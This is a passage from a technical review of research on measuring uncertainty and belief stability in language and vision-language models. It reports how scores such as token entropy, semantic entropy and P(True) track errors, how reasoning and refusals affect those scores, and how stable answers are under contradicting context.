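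Benchmarks with short and long answers also differ in other ways, so Seifi and colleagues asked the models the same 218 questions twice, first for a brief answer and then for a detailed one. Accuracy hardly changed (55.4 and 54.6 percent), but the AUROC of token entropy fell from 0.74 to 0.57, while that of P(True) rose from 0.63 to 0.73. A long answer contains many tokens whose entropy is largely unrelated to whether the answer is right. It also gives the model more to judge when it assesses its own answer.

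Removing the options from multiple-choice questions had less effect on token entropy's AUROC, which rose only from 0.76 to 0.79 even though accuracy fell from 65 to 36 percent. Semantic entropy's AUROC rose more, from 0.74 to 0.80, because free answers vary more between samples than option numbers do.

Model size mattered mainly for P(True). Its average AUROC rose from 0.66 in the 2-billion-parameter models to 0.75 in those with 26 billion or more, so the larger models were better at judging their own answers. The average AUROC for token entropy stayed at 0.67 or 0.68.

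Even the best scores missed many errors. Suppose a system skips the questions it is least certain about, so that it gets only 20 percent of the questions it answers wrong. At the average short-answer accuracy of 62 percent, a score that ranked every right answer above every wrong one would let the system answer 77.5 percent of the questions (the 62 percent it gets right plus 15.5 percent it gets wrong). With kernel language entropy, it could answer 51 percent. Seifi and colleagues attribute the gap to confident errors, which no score ranked as uncertain.

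### When every sample gives the same wrong answer

On multiple-choice questions, ten samples from these models contained only 1.4 to 2.3 different answers on average, so many wrong answers had a semantic entropy of zero. In one example, a model had to identify the letter marking ancient Egypt on a map. All ten samples gave the same wrong letter, but the token entropy was 0.42, higher than on 84 percent of the benchmark's questions. If the entropy is in nats and the model was choosing between two letters, it gave that letter a probability of about 0.85. All ten samples would then match about 20 percent of the time, so their agreement overstated the model's certainty.

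A model can evidently rate an answer as false even when it would give that answer every time. Qwen3-VL-32B gave a wrong answer when asked whether a door was made of wool or metal, with zero token entropy and full agreement between samples. When it assessed that answer, it gave "False" a probability of 1.00.

These zeros come partly from the sampling settings. At each step, Seifi and colleagues' models could choose only from the most probable tokens that together reach a probability of 0.9. If one option has a probability of 0.91, the others are excluded, so every sample is the same and both entropies are zero. Other answers may therefore have a combined probability of up to 0.1 even when the entropy is zero.

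The same cut-off helps explain why token entropy works poorly at a temperature of 0.1. That temperature raises every probability to the tenth power before rescaling, so on a two-option question, a top probability of 0.56 becomes about 0.92, and the cut-off then removes the other option. Nearly all two-option answers would therefore have zero entropy, including those the model was close to changing.

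In *Visual Semantic Entropy*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe a model that answered "pouch" in every sample when shown a picture of a bag. After they added slight random noise to the picture, the samples included "pouch", "bag" and "pocket", so the original image seems to have caused the earlier agreement.

To test this explanation, they converted the model's internal representation of each part of an image into probabilities over words, and used the average entropy to measure visual uncertainty. They then looked only at wrong answers, on images chosen to contradict what the question's wording suggests. Semantic entropy was high when visual uncertainty was high, and low when it was low. Adding noise to the images raised semantic entropy in the group with low visual uncertainty too.

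On all the images in that benchmark, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.535 in Qwen2.5-VL and 0.660 in Gemma 3. Ta and colleagues' score, which combines the noise with a different way of comparing answers, reached 0.650 and 0.665, a large improvement in Qwen2.5-VL but a negligible one in Gemma 3. On a benchmark of ordinary photographs, adding noise but keeping semantic entropy raised the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.06 in three models. Seifi and colleagues found no such gain from blurring images (AUROC 0.67 with and without blurring), so the benefit may depend on the kind of change or on the questions.

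### Reasoning raises confidence in right and wrong answers

When a model reasons before it answers, its token probabilities become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Welch and colleagues measured this with the prediction rejection ratio, which is based on how quickly the error rate falls as one discards the least confident answers. A perfect ranking scores 1, a random one scores 0, and a negative score is worse than random. They tested Qwen3-VL-8B with and without an instruction to reason:

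| Question set | Token entropy, no reasoning | Token entropy, reasoning | Agreement, no reasoning | Agreement, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista (mathematics) | 0.413 | 0.171 | 0.345 | 0.684 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision (expert subjects) | 0.479 | 0.376 | 0.107 | 0.434 |
| OK-VQA (general knowledge) | 0.510 | 0.174 | 0.436 | 0.478 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet (cat and dog breeds) | 0.735 | 0.205 | 0.525 | 0.264 |

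Reasoning made token entropy less useful on all four sets, even though it raised accuracy on MathVista from 63.6 to 70.4 percent. Agreement among ten samples became more useful on three sets, because each sample contains new reasoning that may lead to a different answer. Agreement became less useful on the fourth set, pet breeds, where reasoning also lowered accuracy. In a version of the model trained to reason, token entropy scored −0.056 on MathVista, while agreement scored 0.767.

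In one example, a model had to read a length of 2 inches from an image. It answered 3 inches both with and without reasoning. When it reasoned, its confidence rose sharply as it approached the wrong answer and ended higher than it was without reasoning.

Welch and colleagues stress that confidence rose by about the same amount on right and wrong answers. That alone would not damage a ranking, since adding 0.1 to every score leaves the order unchanged. The damage comes from confidence rising more on some questions than on others. If reasoning raises confidence in one wrong answer from 0.50 to 0.98 and in one right answer from 0.80 to 0.95, the wrong answer then ranks above the right one.

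The rise probably occurs because the reasoning usually states the answer before the model gives it. Welch and colleagues tested this on 3,900 OK-VQA questions by masking every mention of the final answer in the reasoning and recalculating the answer's probability. The answers stayed the same, but the rejection ratio of that probability rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 it had without reasoning. Masking the same number of random words raised it only to 0.210. The length of the reasoning does not explain the rise in confidence, because longer reasoning went with lower confidence.

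P(correct) has the same problem if researchers measure it after the model has reasoned, as Zhao and colleagues may have done. At that point, it shows little more than whether the reasoning reached the right answer.

In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) found that small changes to an image could leave a model's answer the same but shift its confidence so far that wrong answers ranked above right ones. They chose the changes to produce this effect, so the result does not show how often it happens in ordinary use.

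### Refusals and answer length

A score can also seem to detect uncertainty when it mostly reflects the length of the answer. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found this problem in *VLM-UQBench*, using photographs and questions from blind people. They selected 150 clear cases, 150 with poor images, 150 with unclear questions, and 122 in which the question did not fit the image well. Their AUROC measures how well a score separates the problematic cases from the clear ones, rather than wrong answers from right ones.

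On poor images, answer length alone did better than semantic entropy for Gemma 4 12B (0.87 against 0.77), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (0.84 against 0.72) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.78 against 0.67). These models often refused to answer when the image was poor, and a refusal is usually longer than an answer such as "soup". The table shows six of the nine models. Its last column gives the AUROC of the best score based on repeated samples, after Wang and colleagues controlled for answer length.

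| Model | Refusals, poor images | Refusals, clear cases | AUROC of length alone | Best score after length control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 71% | 3% | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63% | 3% | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51% | 1% | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% | 2% | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 24% | 0% | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8% | 1% | 0.50 | 0.85 |

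For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best score was no better than chance after accounting for length. InternVL3.5-8B rarely refused, and for that model length was useless, while the best score reached 0.85.

The refusal rates alone account for much of the effect. Scoring each refusal 1 and every other answer 0 gives an AUROC of 1/2 plus half the difference between the two refusal rates. For Gemma 4 12B, that is 0.50 + (0.71 − 0.03)/2, or 0.84. The same calculation gives 0.80 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 0.72 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In all three models, this score would therefore have a higher AUROC than semantic entropy. Consistent refusals may even make semantic entropy a worse measure, because they lower it and make a poor image look like a clear one.

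The prompt and other settings also affect the results. When Wang and colleagues asked four of the models for short answers, refusals on poor images fell from 27–71 percent to 11–43 percent, and answer length lost its advantage in Gemma 4 12B. They had also limited answers to 20 tokens, which cut off 84 to 97 percent of the answers from five open models, so the scores for those models mostly reflect the beginnings of answers. Answer length had less effect on the results for unclear questions, where the best score stayed above 0.60 in all nine models after controlling for length.

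Another of their tests comes closer to measuring robustness. They altered computer-generated scenes, or the questions about them, and looked for answers that changed from right to wrong. Adding black and white specks to the image caused such errors on 40.9 percent of the questions Qwen2.5-VL-7B was asked about the attributes of objects. Across alterations, the increase in a score after the alteration separated right-to-wrong changes from other cases with a median AUROC of only 0.60. The score on the altered input did better, at 0.69. Both measures require the model's output after the alteration, whereas Zhao and colleagues tried to predict errors from its output beforehand.

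### Why no study compares entropy with P(correct)

Several of these studies use the probability of the model's own answer as a score. This equals P(correct) only when the model is right.

Seifi, Welch, Ta and their colleagues wanted to predict whether an answer is right. A comparison with P(correct) would have been nearly circular, because P(correct) already contains that information. On two-option questions, its AUROC would be 1 however poor the model was. For Wang and colleagues, the comparison would have been difficult because many of their problematic cases have no clear right answer.

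Zhang and colleagues' test could support a fair comparison of entropy and P(correct). If researchers treat the image as correct, they can measure both with the image alone, then see which better predicts whether the model keeps its answer when it reads a false text. Zhang and colleagues kept only cases where the model had read the image correctly, so knowing the correct answer would give P(correct) no advantage.

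Without such a test, these studies neither confirm nor contradict Zhao and colleagues' result in other models, but they do give a reason to be careful with its size. The AUROC of P(correct) was on average 0.10 higher than that of entropy. In Seifi and colleagues' data, changing the temperature alone moved the AUROC of token entropy by 0.13 on short answers, so measuring entropy differently could shrink or enlarge the advantage. Seifi and colleagues' multiple-choice questions have answer keys, and their models' token probabilities are available. Researchers could therefore compute both measures from the same outputs at several temperatures, then test which answers survive a change to the prompt.

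## Does a high probability on the correct answer mean the knowledge is stable?

A high P(correct) shows that a model is likely to give the right answer under the current prompt, but not how easily new information could change that answer. Xu and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B on questions it had answered correctly in every sample. When they added an invented conversation in which other AI systems all gave the same plausible wrong answer, its accuracy fell to 33.8 percent. For example, a model that had always named Marcelo Viana as a vice-president of the International Mathematical Union switched to Jacob Palis when the other systems all gave that name. Some of the original answers may have been less certain than they seemed, since matching samples do not establish certainty.

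### Peer pressure and source credibility

For their main tests, Xu and colleagues collected 2,000 facts that do not change over time, drawn equally from science, the arts, the social sciences and sport. They paired each fact with a plausible wrong answer, such as Leibniz where the right answer is Newton. They used four models with about 30 billion parameters and tested each model only on the questions it had answered correctly in every sample.

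The peer-pressure test follows Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people often agreed with a group's obviously wrong answer. The model reads replies from several other "participants" before it answers. In one version, the participants give the wrong answer. In the other, they only state true facts about Leibniz, which may make his name a more likely answer without contradicting anything the model has learned.

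The source-credibility test uses documents instead of participants. Some contain false claims, and others contain true but irrelevant facts about the wrong answer. Xu and colleagues attribute them to sources ranging from friends and blogs to academic papers and famous news outlets. More credible sources reduced the model's accuracy more. In the peer-pressure test, the model was much more accurate when one participant gave the right answer than when the group was unanimously wrong, as Asch found with people.

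### Neighbor-Consistency Belief

Xu and colleagues suspected that an answer is more stable when the model also knows related facts. Their score, Neighbor-Consistency Belief (NCB), combines the share of right answers to the target question with the shares for m "neighbour" questions:

NCB = p(target) × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Each fact has about eight neighbours on average. Some are yes-or-no questions about the right answer's attributes or about what follows from it. Others are multiple-choice questions that separate the right answer from similar ones.

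Suppose a model always says that Ada Voss founded the Halden Observatory (both are invented). It is also asked three neighbouring questions, 10 times each. It answers correctly 10 times on whether Voss was an astronomer, 8 times on whether she was alive when the observatory opened, and once on which of three people discovered a certain comet. The cube root of 1.0 × 0.8 × 0.1 is 0.43, so NCB is 1 × 0.43 = 0.43. If the model got the comet question right 8 times, NCB would be 0.86. P(correct) on the original question is 1 in both cases. If the model always gets one neighbour wrong, NCB is zero however well it does on the others, so one badly written question can invalidate the score.

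NCB rests on a Bayesian argument. A model should get nearly all of a fact's neighbours right if the fact belongs to a connected body of knowledge, but do little better than guess if it memorised the fact in isolation. With five yes-or-no neighbours and three three-option ones, guessing would get all eight right about once in 864 attempts, so getting them all right is strong evidence against guessing. It is weaker evidence of connected knowledge, because the model could have memorised all the facts separately.

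The table shows how far accuracy fell, in percent, after a single piece of interfering text. It compares the 35 percent of facts with the highest NCB to the 35 percent with the lowest.

| Model | Peer pressure: high NCB | Peer pressure: low NCB | Sources: high NCB | Sources: low NCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0 | 25.7 | 12.8 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 17.6 | 28.8 | 14.6 | 24.3 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 11.3 | 22.6 | 12.3 | 22.1 |
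| OLMo 2 32B | 18.7 | 28.3 | 11.8 | 19.3 |

In every model, low-NCB answers were less stable than high-NCB ones, although sampled P(correct) was at or near 1 for both. When a group unanimously gave a wrong answer, Qwen3-30B's accuracy was 81 percent on high-NCB facts and 62 percent on low-NCB ones. Both figures are far above the 33.8 percent from the first experiment, which also used a unanimous group, so the size of the drop in accuracy depends heavily on the set-up. These accuracies exclude samples in which the model declined to answer. The Thinking model declined more often on low-NCB facts, which may hide part of its instability.

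One of the failures shows that a model's correct answer can change when the model lacks a neighbouring fact. The model correctly answered in every sample that a railway in Waldo County, Maine, started in Belfast, but when asked separately, it answered that Belfast is not in Waldo County. When it was then given a document stating that Burnham Junction is in Waldo County, it changed its answer to Burnham Junction.

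NCB may also be measuring how well known a fact is. On a ten-point popularity scale, the typical high-NCB fact scored about 7 and the typical low-NCB fact about 4. The high-NCB facts were easier too. Comparing equally popular facts would show whether the neighbours add information beyond popularity.

NCB requires more labelled answers than P(correct) because it needs the correct answer for every neighbour as well as for the target. But all or nearly all of the target answers were right at the start, so NCB's success here cannot come from separating initially right answers from wrong ones, which was the problem with the AUROC comparison by Zhao and colleagues.

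A training experiment supports the same point about P(correct). Xu and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-32B 100 facts that it had got wrong. Training on paraphrased questions and answers raised accuracy to 92.4 percent under an ordinary prompt, but only to 30.9 percent under the two kinds of pressure. They then trained the model further, rewarding it for giving the same answer distribution with and without surrounding text. Accuracy under an ordinary prompt barely changed (93.0 percent), but accuracy under pressure roughly doubled, to 60.6 percent. This second stage added 30,000 examples, so the extra training may account for some of the gain.

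### Consistent models that make more mistakes

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) found that more consistent models were more prone to medical mistakes. They asked each of ten models to produce something that met a condition, then asked the same model to check it. In one test, the model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" was correct, then tried to solve it. The consistency score is how often the two steps agreed across twelve such tests, adjusted for chance.

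The researchers compared this consistency score with how often each model repeated mistakes that doctors had confirmed in realistic clinical cases. Even after they accounted for accuracy on medical exam questions, a 0.1 increase in consistency was associated with about 12 percent higher odds of repeating a mistake.

This is compatible with the NCB result because the two scores measure different kinds of consistency. NCB rises only when the neighbouring answers are right. Mancoridis and Hitzig's score doesn't use an answer key, so a model that always applies the same wrong rule for when chest pain is urgent can get a perfect score. Its mistakes would resemble the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied.

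Xu and colleagues also compared facts within one model, while the medical result comes from comparing different models. When Mancoridis and Hitzig gave each model its own baseline in the regression, the coefficient on consistency fell from 1.116 to 0.147 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.66). The two kinds of comparison can give opposite results on the same data. For example, one model might make mistakes on 20 percent of the concepts it applies most consistently and 30 percent of the others, while a second model, more consistent overall, makes mistakes on 40 and 50 percent. Within each model, mistakes would then be less common on the concepts it applies most consistently, but the more consistent model would make more mistakes.

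Ten models are a small sample for this comparison. The association also weakened substantially when Mancoridis and Hitzig left out one test, in which a model judges a correct answer that has an incomplete explanation. Their result may therefore reflect tolerance of incomplete reasoning more than general consistency.

### The Factual Robustness Score

Another way to test an answer is to keep the prompt the same and make the sampling noisier. Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, start with questions that a model answers correctly at a temperature of zero. They raise the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 in steps of 0.2 and sample ten answers at each step. The breaking temperature, t, is the first at which fewer than half of the answers are right. They combine it with H, the average token entropy of the original answer on a scale from 0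 to 1:

f = (1 − H)^d × (t + 1) − H / (t + 1)

FRS = (f + 1) / (f + 2)

FRS stands for Factual Robustness Score, and d sets how heavily the score penalises entropy. With d = 1, an answer with an entropy of 0.1 that breaks at 1.6 has an f of 2.30 and an FRS of 0.77. An answer with an entropy of 0.4 that breaks at 0.8 has an FRS of 0.65.

Answers that survive every temperature score 1. Any other answer can score at most 0.80, which requires zero entropy and a breaking temperature of 2.0. GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.923, so at least 61 percent of its answers survived every temperature. The weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B, averaged 0.761.

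The score measures stability under random sampling, without any new information. For a one-token answer, the breaking temperature can be calculated from the probabilities the model already gives. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.90 at a temperature of 1. If a single rival has the other 0.10, the right answer stays above one half at every temperature. If 100 rivals have 0.001 each, it falls below one half at a temperature of about 1.48. P(correct) is 0.90 in both cases, so the breaking temperature does add information, but only about the rivals.

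That information can be misleading when someone gives the model a false document. If the document multiplies the odds of the answer it names by ten, the single rival overtakes the right answer (0.10 × 10 is more than 0.90), even though the right answer in that case holds up however high the temperature. Any one of the 100 rivals would still be far behind (0.001 × 10 is 0.01).

Answer length also matters, because each extra token is another chance for an error. Fastowski and colleagues suggest that this is why numbers were more robust than people's names in all five models. Entropy and the breaking temperature were only loosely related, with correlations between −0.11 and −0.55, so neither could replace the other in the score.

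### Strength and resilience

Epistemologists often use the word resilience for how well a belief holds up under new evidence, which can differ between beliefs of equal strength. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely at the start, an ideal observer who has seen k heads in n tosses gives the next toss this probability of heads:

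P(heads) = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

An observer who has seen one head in 2 coin tosses and another who has seen 20 heads in 40 both give heads a probability of 0.50. After ten more heads in a row, the first observer's probability rises to 0.86 and the second's only to 0.60. Their distributions were identical before the new tosses, so no one could have distinguished them by entropy, top probability or P(correct).

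Li and colleagues measure resilience as a "weight", the number of new tosses that the old belief is worth. They show a model some tosses, add m new ones, and vary the proportion of heads in each set. If a is the effect of the old proportion on the model's final estimate and S is the effect of the new one, then:

weight = m × a / S

An ideal observer who has seen 32 old tosses and 16 new ones has an a of 0.64 and an S of 0.32. This gives a weight of 16 × (0.64 / 0.32) = 32, which matches the number of old tosses.

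A list of 64 coin tosses and a sentence giving only the number of heads and tails contain the same evidence about the coin's bias. But across nine models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the list had a weight of 20 to 53 and the sentence had a weight of 9 to 151. Even when Li and colleagues matched the two forms so that the model's estimate was the same for both, the estimates usually moved apart after the same 16 new tosses. Larger models came no closer to 64. Weights of 58 to 67 appeared only when the model first wrote out the counts in its reasoning.

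All of this evidence was in the prompt, so the experiment does not show how models treat facts they learned in training. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) study such facts in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. A model may support "Oslo is in Norway" as strongly as "Paris is in France". If it also rates "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, its belief about Oslo is less secure.

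A classifier trained on a model's activations estimates how likely the model is to treat a statement as true, false or neither. A similar classifier does this for sentences of the form "Given x, P", where P is a claim the model believes and x is another claim it does not reject. The stability of P is the share of claims x for which P stays above the model's threshold for belief. If P stays above it for 15 of 20 claims, its stability is 0.75.

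The strength of a belief typically explained 39 to 47 percent of the variation in its stability. Dies and colleagues then challenged the models repeatedly in conversation. Among beliefs of matched strength, the less stable ones moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. That count reflects only the direction of the difference, which may have been small in some combinations.

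### When a document contradicts the model

The probability of a model's answer still helps to predict whether the model will keep that answer when a document contradicts it. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models on 1,294 facts, first without a document and then with one that sometimes gave an altered answer. For every 10-point rise in the probability of a model's original answer, the rate at which it adopted the document's answer fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the model and subject. A rise from 0.50 to 0.90 would therefore reduce that rate by only 4 to 18 points.

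When GPT-4o's own answer was right and the document was wrong, it followed the document about 61 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus. Models were less likely to adopt absurd alterations, such as "Miameme" for Miami, than plausible ones, such as Fort Lauderdale. GPT-4 also followed the document more often when the prompt told it to adhere strictly to the document.

Wu and colleagues used the probabilities to correct some of these errors. They ranked the probability of the answer given without a document against those of other answers given without one, did the same for the answer given with a document, and kept whichever answer ranked higher. On questions where the model's own answer or the document was right, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5 to 75.4 percent. But it also wrongly rejected a correct document more often, with the rate rising from 2.1 to 8.5 percent.

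More recent work shows that documents can change answers for poor reasons. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) gave four models documents that opposed their initial answers to contested yes-or-no questions. Several different documents changed 63 to 68 percent of the answers, while several paraphrases of one document changed 70 to 77 percent. A paraphrase contains no new evidence, so it would hardly affect an ideal reasoner's answer. Different documents changed more answers than paraphrases only when there were one or two, at least in Llama 3.1 70B.

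Naphade also reports that probabilities shift less in larger models. A curve fitted to ten models implies an average shift of about 0.18 at 1 billion parameters and 0.12 at 70 billion, and it explains about half of the variation between the models. Because the questions are contested, a smaller shift means a more stable answer, but not necessarily a more accurate one.

*Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) tests whether correct answers are stable by asking models the same question with a correct context and with a wrong one. On questions the models had answered correctly without any context, Qwen3.5-35B was right only 8.2 percent of the time after reading a wrong context, and Llama 3.1 8B only 12.0 percent. In one analysis using an ordinary prompt, Llama gave a wrong answer in 19.9 percent of these cases and no answer in most of the rest.

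Pham Van and Tran found that measuring how much the context changes the model's probabilities helped to detect such conflicts but not to settle them. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the distance between two distributions, which was higher for wrong contexts than for right ones. But among wrong contexts, it averaged 0.375 when Llama had learned the right answer and 0.367 when it had not, so it did not help to determine whether the model's own answer deserved more trust.

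Resisting a document is useful only if the document is wrong. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, and a model's memory is right 70 percent of the time. A model that always answers from memory averages 0.4. One that always follows the document averages 0.8 if 90 percent of documents are right, but −0.6 if only 20 percent are. Pham Van and Tran prove that no fixed rule can beat the best policy that accounts for how reliable the documents are. A model that never changed its answer would pass every test of stability in this section, but it could never learn from a correction.

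### A low P(correct) does not prove ignorance

A wrong context can also lower the probability of the right answer without erasing what the model knows. When Pham Van and Tran had the models write down relevant facts before answering, accuracy on the same questions with wrong contexts rose from 8.2 to 67.0 percent in Qwen and from 12.0 to 32.2 percent in Llama.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden knowledge without using misleading text. They asked three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 facts, such as who wrote a book or which company made a product, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. On 56 percent of the questions, every sampled answer was wrong. They then added the right answer to the list and scored all the candidates in two ways. The external scores used only the model's output probabilities, including its probability of calling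 an answer true. The internal score came from a simple classifier they trained on the model's activations for right and wrong answers to other questions.

"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" defines knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer scores higher. For example, Gemma 2 9B was asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its model code with a BMW engine. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. Two right and four wrong candidates make eight pairs, and the output probabilities ranked three of them correctly. A classifier trained on the model's internal states ranked all eight correctly and put "Volvo Buses" first, an answer the model had not produced in any of 1,000 samples.

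Overall, on 9 percent of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. The figure was 7.2 percent when questions where a differently worded right answer had appeared were excluded. An answer that fails to appear in 1,000 samples is likely to have a probability below 0.3 percent, so judging by P(correct), the model would seem to know nothing about these facts.

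Such cases made up only about one in eight of the questions on which every sample was wrong, so a very low P(correct) usually did not indicate perfect hidden knowledge. Some may also be luck, since a random score would rank the right answer first 17 percent of the time against five wrong candidates and 2 percent against 50. The better evidence of hidden knowledge is that the classifier ranked pairs more accurately than any external score in all 12 combinations of model and type of fact. Its average advantage was 40 percent, ranging from 14 percent in Llama to 57 percent in Gemma.

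A model's output probabilities may show knowledge that is missing from its answers. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports an example from a test in which models judged whether conclusions follow from their premises. The models' answers were unreliable, but the gap between their raw scores for "yes" and "no" ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones fairly well (0.887), without a classifier or access to activations.

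A bias towards one word can produce this pattern. Suppose "yes" leads "no" by 3 points on every valid conclusion and by 1 point on every invalid one. The model always answers "yes", and its P(correct) on the invalid conclusions is only 0.27. But the size of the lead still separates valid from invalid conclusions perfectly, and raising the cut-off for answering "yes" from 0 to 2 points would make every answer right.

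## When does entropy track correctness?

Entropy tracks correctness when the factors that lower a model's entropy also tend to make its answers right. This isn't guaranteed, since a model can put nearly all its probability on a wrong answer, but in most experiments low entropy goes with fewer errors. The connection is strongest on clear questions with one right answer and on problems within the model's ability.

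### The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption

Many researchers use entropy to follow a model's reasoning. Some stop the reasoning once entropy levels off, and others take falling entropy as a sign that the answer will be right. *ERR+* (2026), for example, reports that token entropy falls more sharply in correct solutions to math problems than in incorrect ones, and bases a training reward on this pattern.

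Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues ask why this should work when entropy doesn't depend on which answer is right. They propose a condition called the Stepwise Informativeness Assumption: reasoning steps that lower the entropy of the final answer must, on average, raise the probability of valid answers. To state it exactly, stop the reasoning after step k and consider the final answers the model could still give. Let Hₖ be their entropy and Pₖ the total probability of the valid ones. The assumption is:

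E[ log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁), given that Hₖ < Hₖ₋₁ ] > 0

E averages over questions and the model's own generated reasoning. The inequality must hold at every step where entropy sometimes falls, but individual steps may still move the model toward a wrong answer.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model starts with a P(correct) of 0.7, which gives an entropy of 0.88 bits. Two-thirds of the time, the first step supports the right answer, which raises P(correct) to 0.8 and lowers entropy to 0.72 bits. Otherwise it introduces a doubt, which lowers P(correct) to 0.5 and raises entropy to 1 bit. If P(correct) is 0.8 after the first step, the second step raises it to 0.95 two-thirds of the time and lowers it to 0.5 otherwise. If it is 0.5, the second step changes nothing. Every step that lowers entropy also raises P(correct), so the assumption holds.

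Now suppose the first step leads from 0.7 to 0.9 three-quarters of the time and to 0.1 otherwise. Entropy falls to 0.47 bits either way, but the average log gain is negative:

¾ log(0.9 / 0.7) + ¼ log(0.1 / 0.7) = −0.30 nats

In the second step, the model becomes surer of the answer it already favours eleven times out of twelve, so its probability on the correct answer goes from 0.9 to 0.98 or from 0.1 to 0.02. Otherwise it switches to the other answer, and the probability goes from 0.9 to 0.02 or from 0.1 to 0.98. Entropy always falls to 0.14 bits, but the average log gain is −0.50 nats, so the assumption fails at this step too. The model always ends up nearly certain of one answer, and about 29 percent of the time that answer is wrong.

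In both examples, P(correct) before a step equals the average of its possible values afterward. This always holds when a model generates its own reasoning, because the earlier probability already accounts for every way the reasoning could continue. A logarithm falls more for a loss than it rises for an equal gain, so the average change in log P(correct) over all steps can't be positive. The assumption can therefore hold only if the model becomes less certain when its reasoning goes wrong. Specifically, some steps must fail to lower entropy, and those steps must reduce log P(correct) on average.

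### Tests on sixteen models

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues argue that training determines whether the assumption holds. Pretraining on general text teaches a model which conclusions usually follow from which arguments, whether or not those conclusions are true. Finetuning on correct worked solutions links the reasoning to correct answers, and reinforcement learning can strengthen that link by rewarding correct answers. They argue that this is what to expect, but do not derive the assumption from any training method.

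Testing the assumption directly would have taken too much computation, so they measured a related correlation. A model wrote out its reasoning for a question, and they sampled 16 continuations from each of a series of regularly spaced points in it. They used the samples to estimate the entropy of the final answer and the surprisal of the right one. As the model becomes more certain, the right answer tends to become more likely if the correlation between the two is positive and less likely if it is negative.

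They tested sixteen models on grade-school word problems (GSM8K), simpler arithmetic problems (SVAMP), multiple-choice science questions (ARC) and competition algebra (MATH). Six of the models came in a base version and an instruction-tuned version:

| Model | GSM8K, base | GSM8K, tuned | ARC, base | ARC, tuned | MATH, base | MATH, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | −0.53 | 0.52 | −0.21 | 0.58 | −0.56 | 0.21 |
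| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.36 | 0.58 | −0.37 | 0.55 | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.67 | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.32 | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.71 | −0.39 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.30 | 0.64 | −0.10 | 0.79 | −0.62 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.73 |

With SVAMP included, the tuned version had the higher correlation in 23 of 24 comparisons. The base Qwen models already had high correlations on the easier sets, so the correlation can appear before instruction tuning. Their pretraining text may have included many worked solutions, but the experiment did not test this.

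The correlation also depends on how often a model favours the right answer. With two possible answers, entropy and the surprisal of the right answer rise and fall together when P(correct) is above 1/2 and move in opposite directions when it is below. The correlation therefore tends to rise as a model becomes more accurate, even if its entropy is no better a guide to its mistakes.

A second test is less open to this objection. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues checked whether entropy partway through the reasoning could separate solutions that ended correctly from those that didn't. In models with a high correlation, the separation was good long before the answer appeared, but in the others it was weaker or absent.

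They also finetuned the base version of Gemma 2 2B on the worked solutions in GSM8K's training set and measured the correlation on the test set as training went on. It started negative, rose steadily and stayed positive, so training on solutions can produce the pattern. We can't tell whether the solutions had to be correct, because they didn't train a comparison model on fluent but wrong ones. Accuracy may also have improved during training and raised the correlation by itself.

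The correlation also depends on the order of the reasoning. Shuffling the tokens of each partial solution lowered it from 0.68 to −0.13 for base Qwen2.5 3B and to about zero for three other models. Shuffling doesn't change the length of the text, so the original correlation was not just a result of the text getting longer.

Some of the lowest correlations came from specialised models on MATH. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a correlation of 0.80 on GSM8K and −0.77 on MATH, and Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B had correlations of 0.50 and −0.54. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues attribute such results to problems too hard for the model, where it grows more certain without getting closer to the answer.

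The length limit could also explain the DeepSeek model's result. The experiment capped all responses at 600 tokens, and models of this kind often write far more on competition problems. A response with no readable answer counted as a "null" answer. If most of the continuations ran out of space, they would all count as null, giving low entropy and a high surprisal for the right answer. The result would then be weak evidence about the model's reasoning.

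### Entropy on knowledge questions

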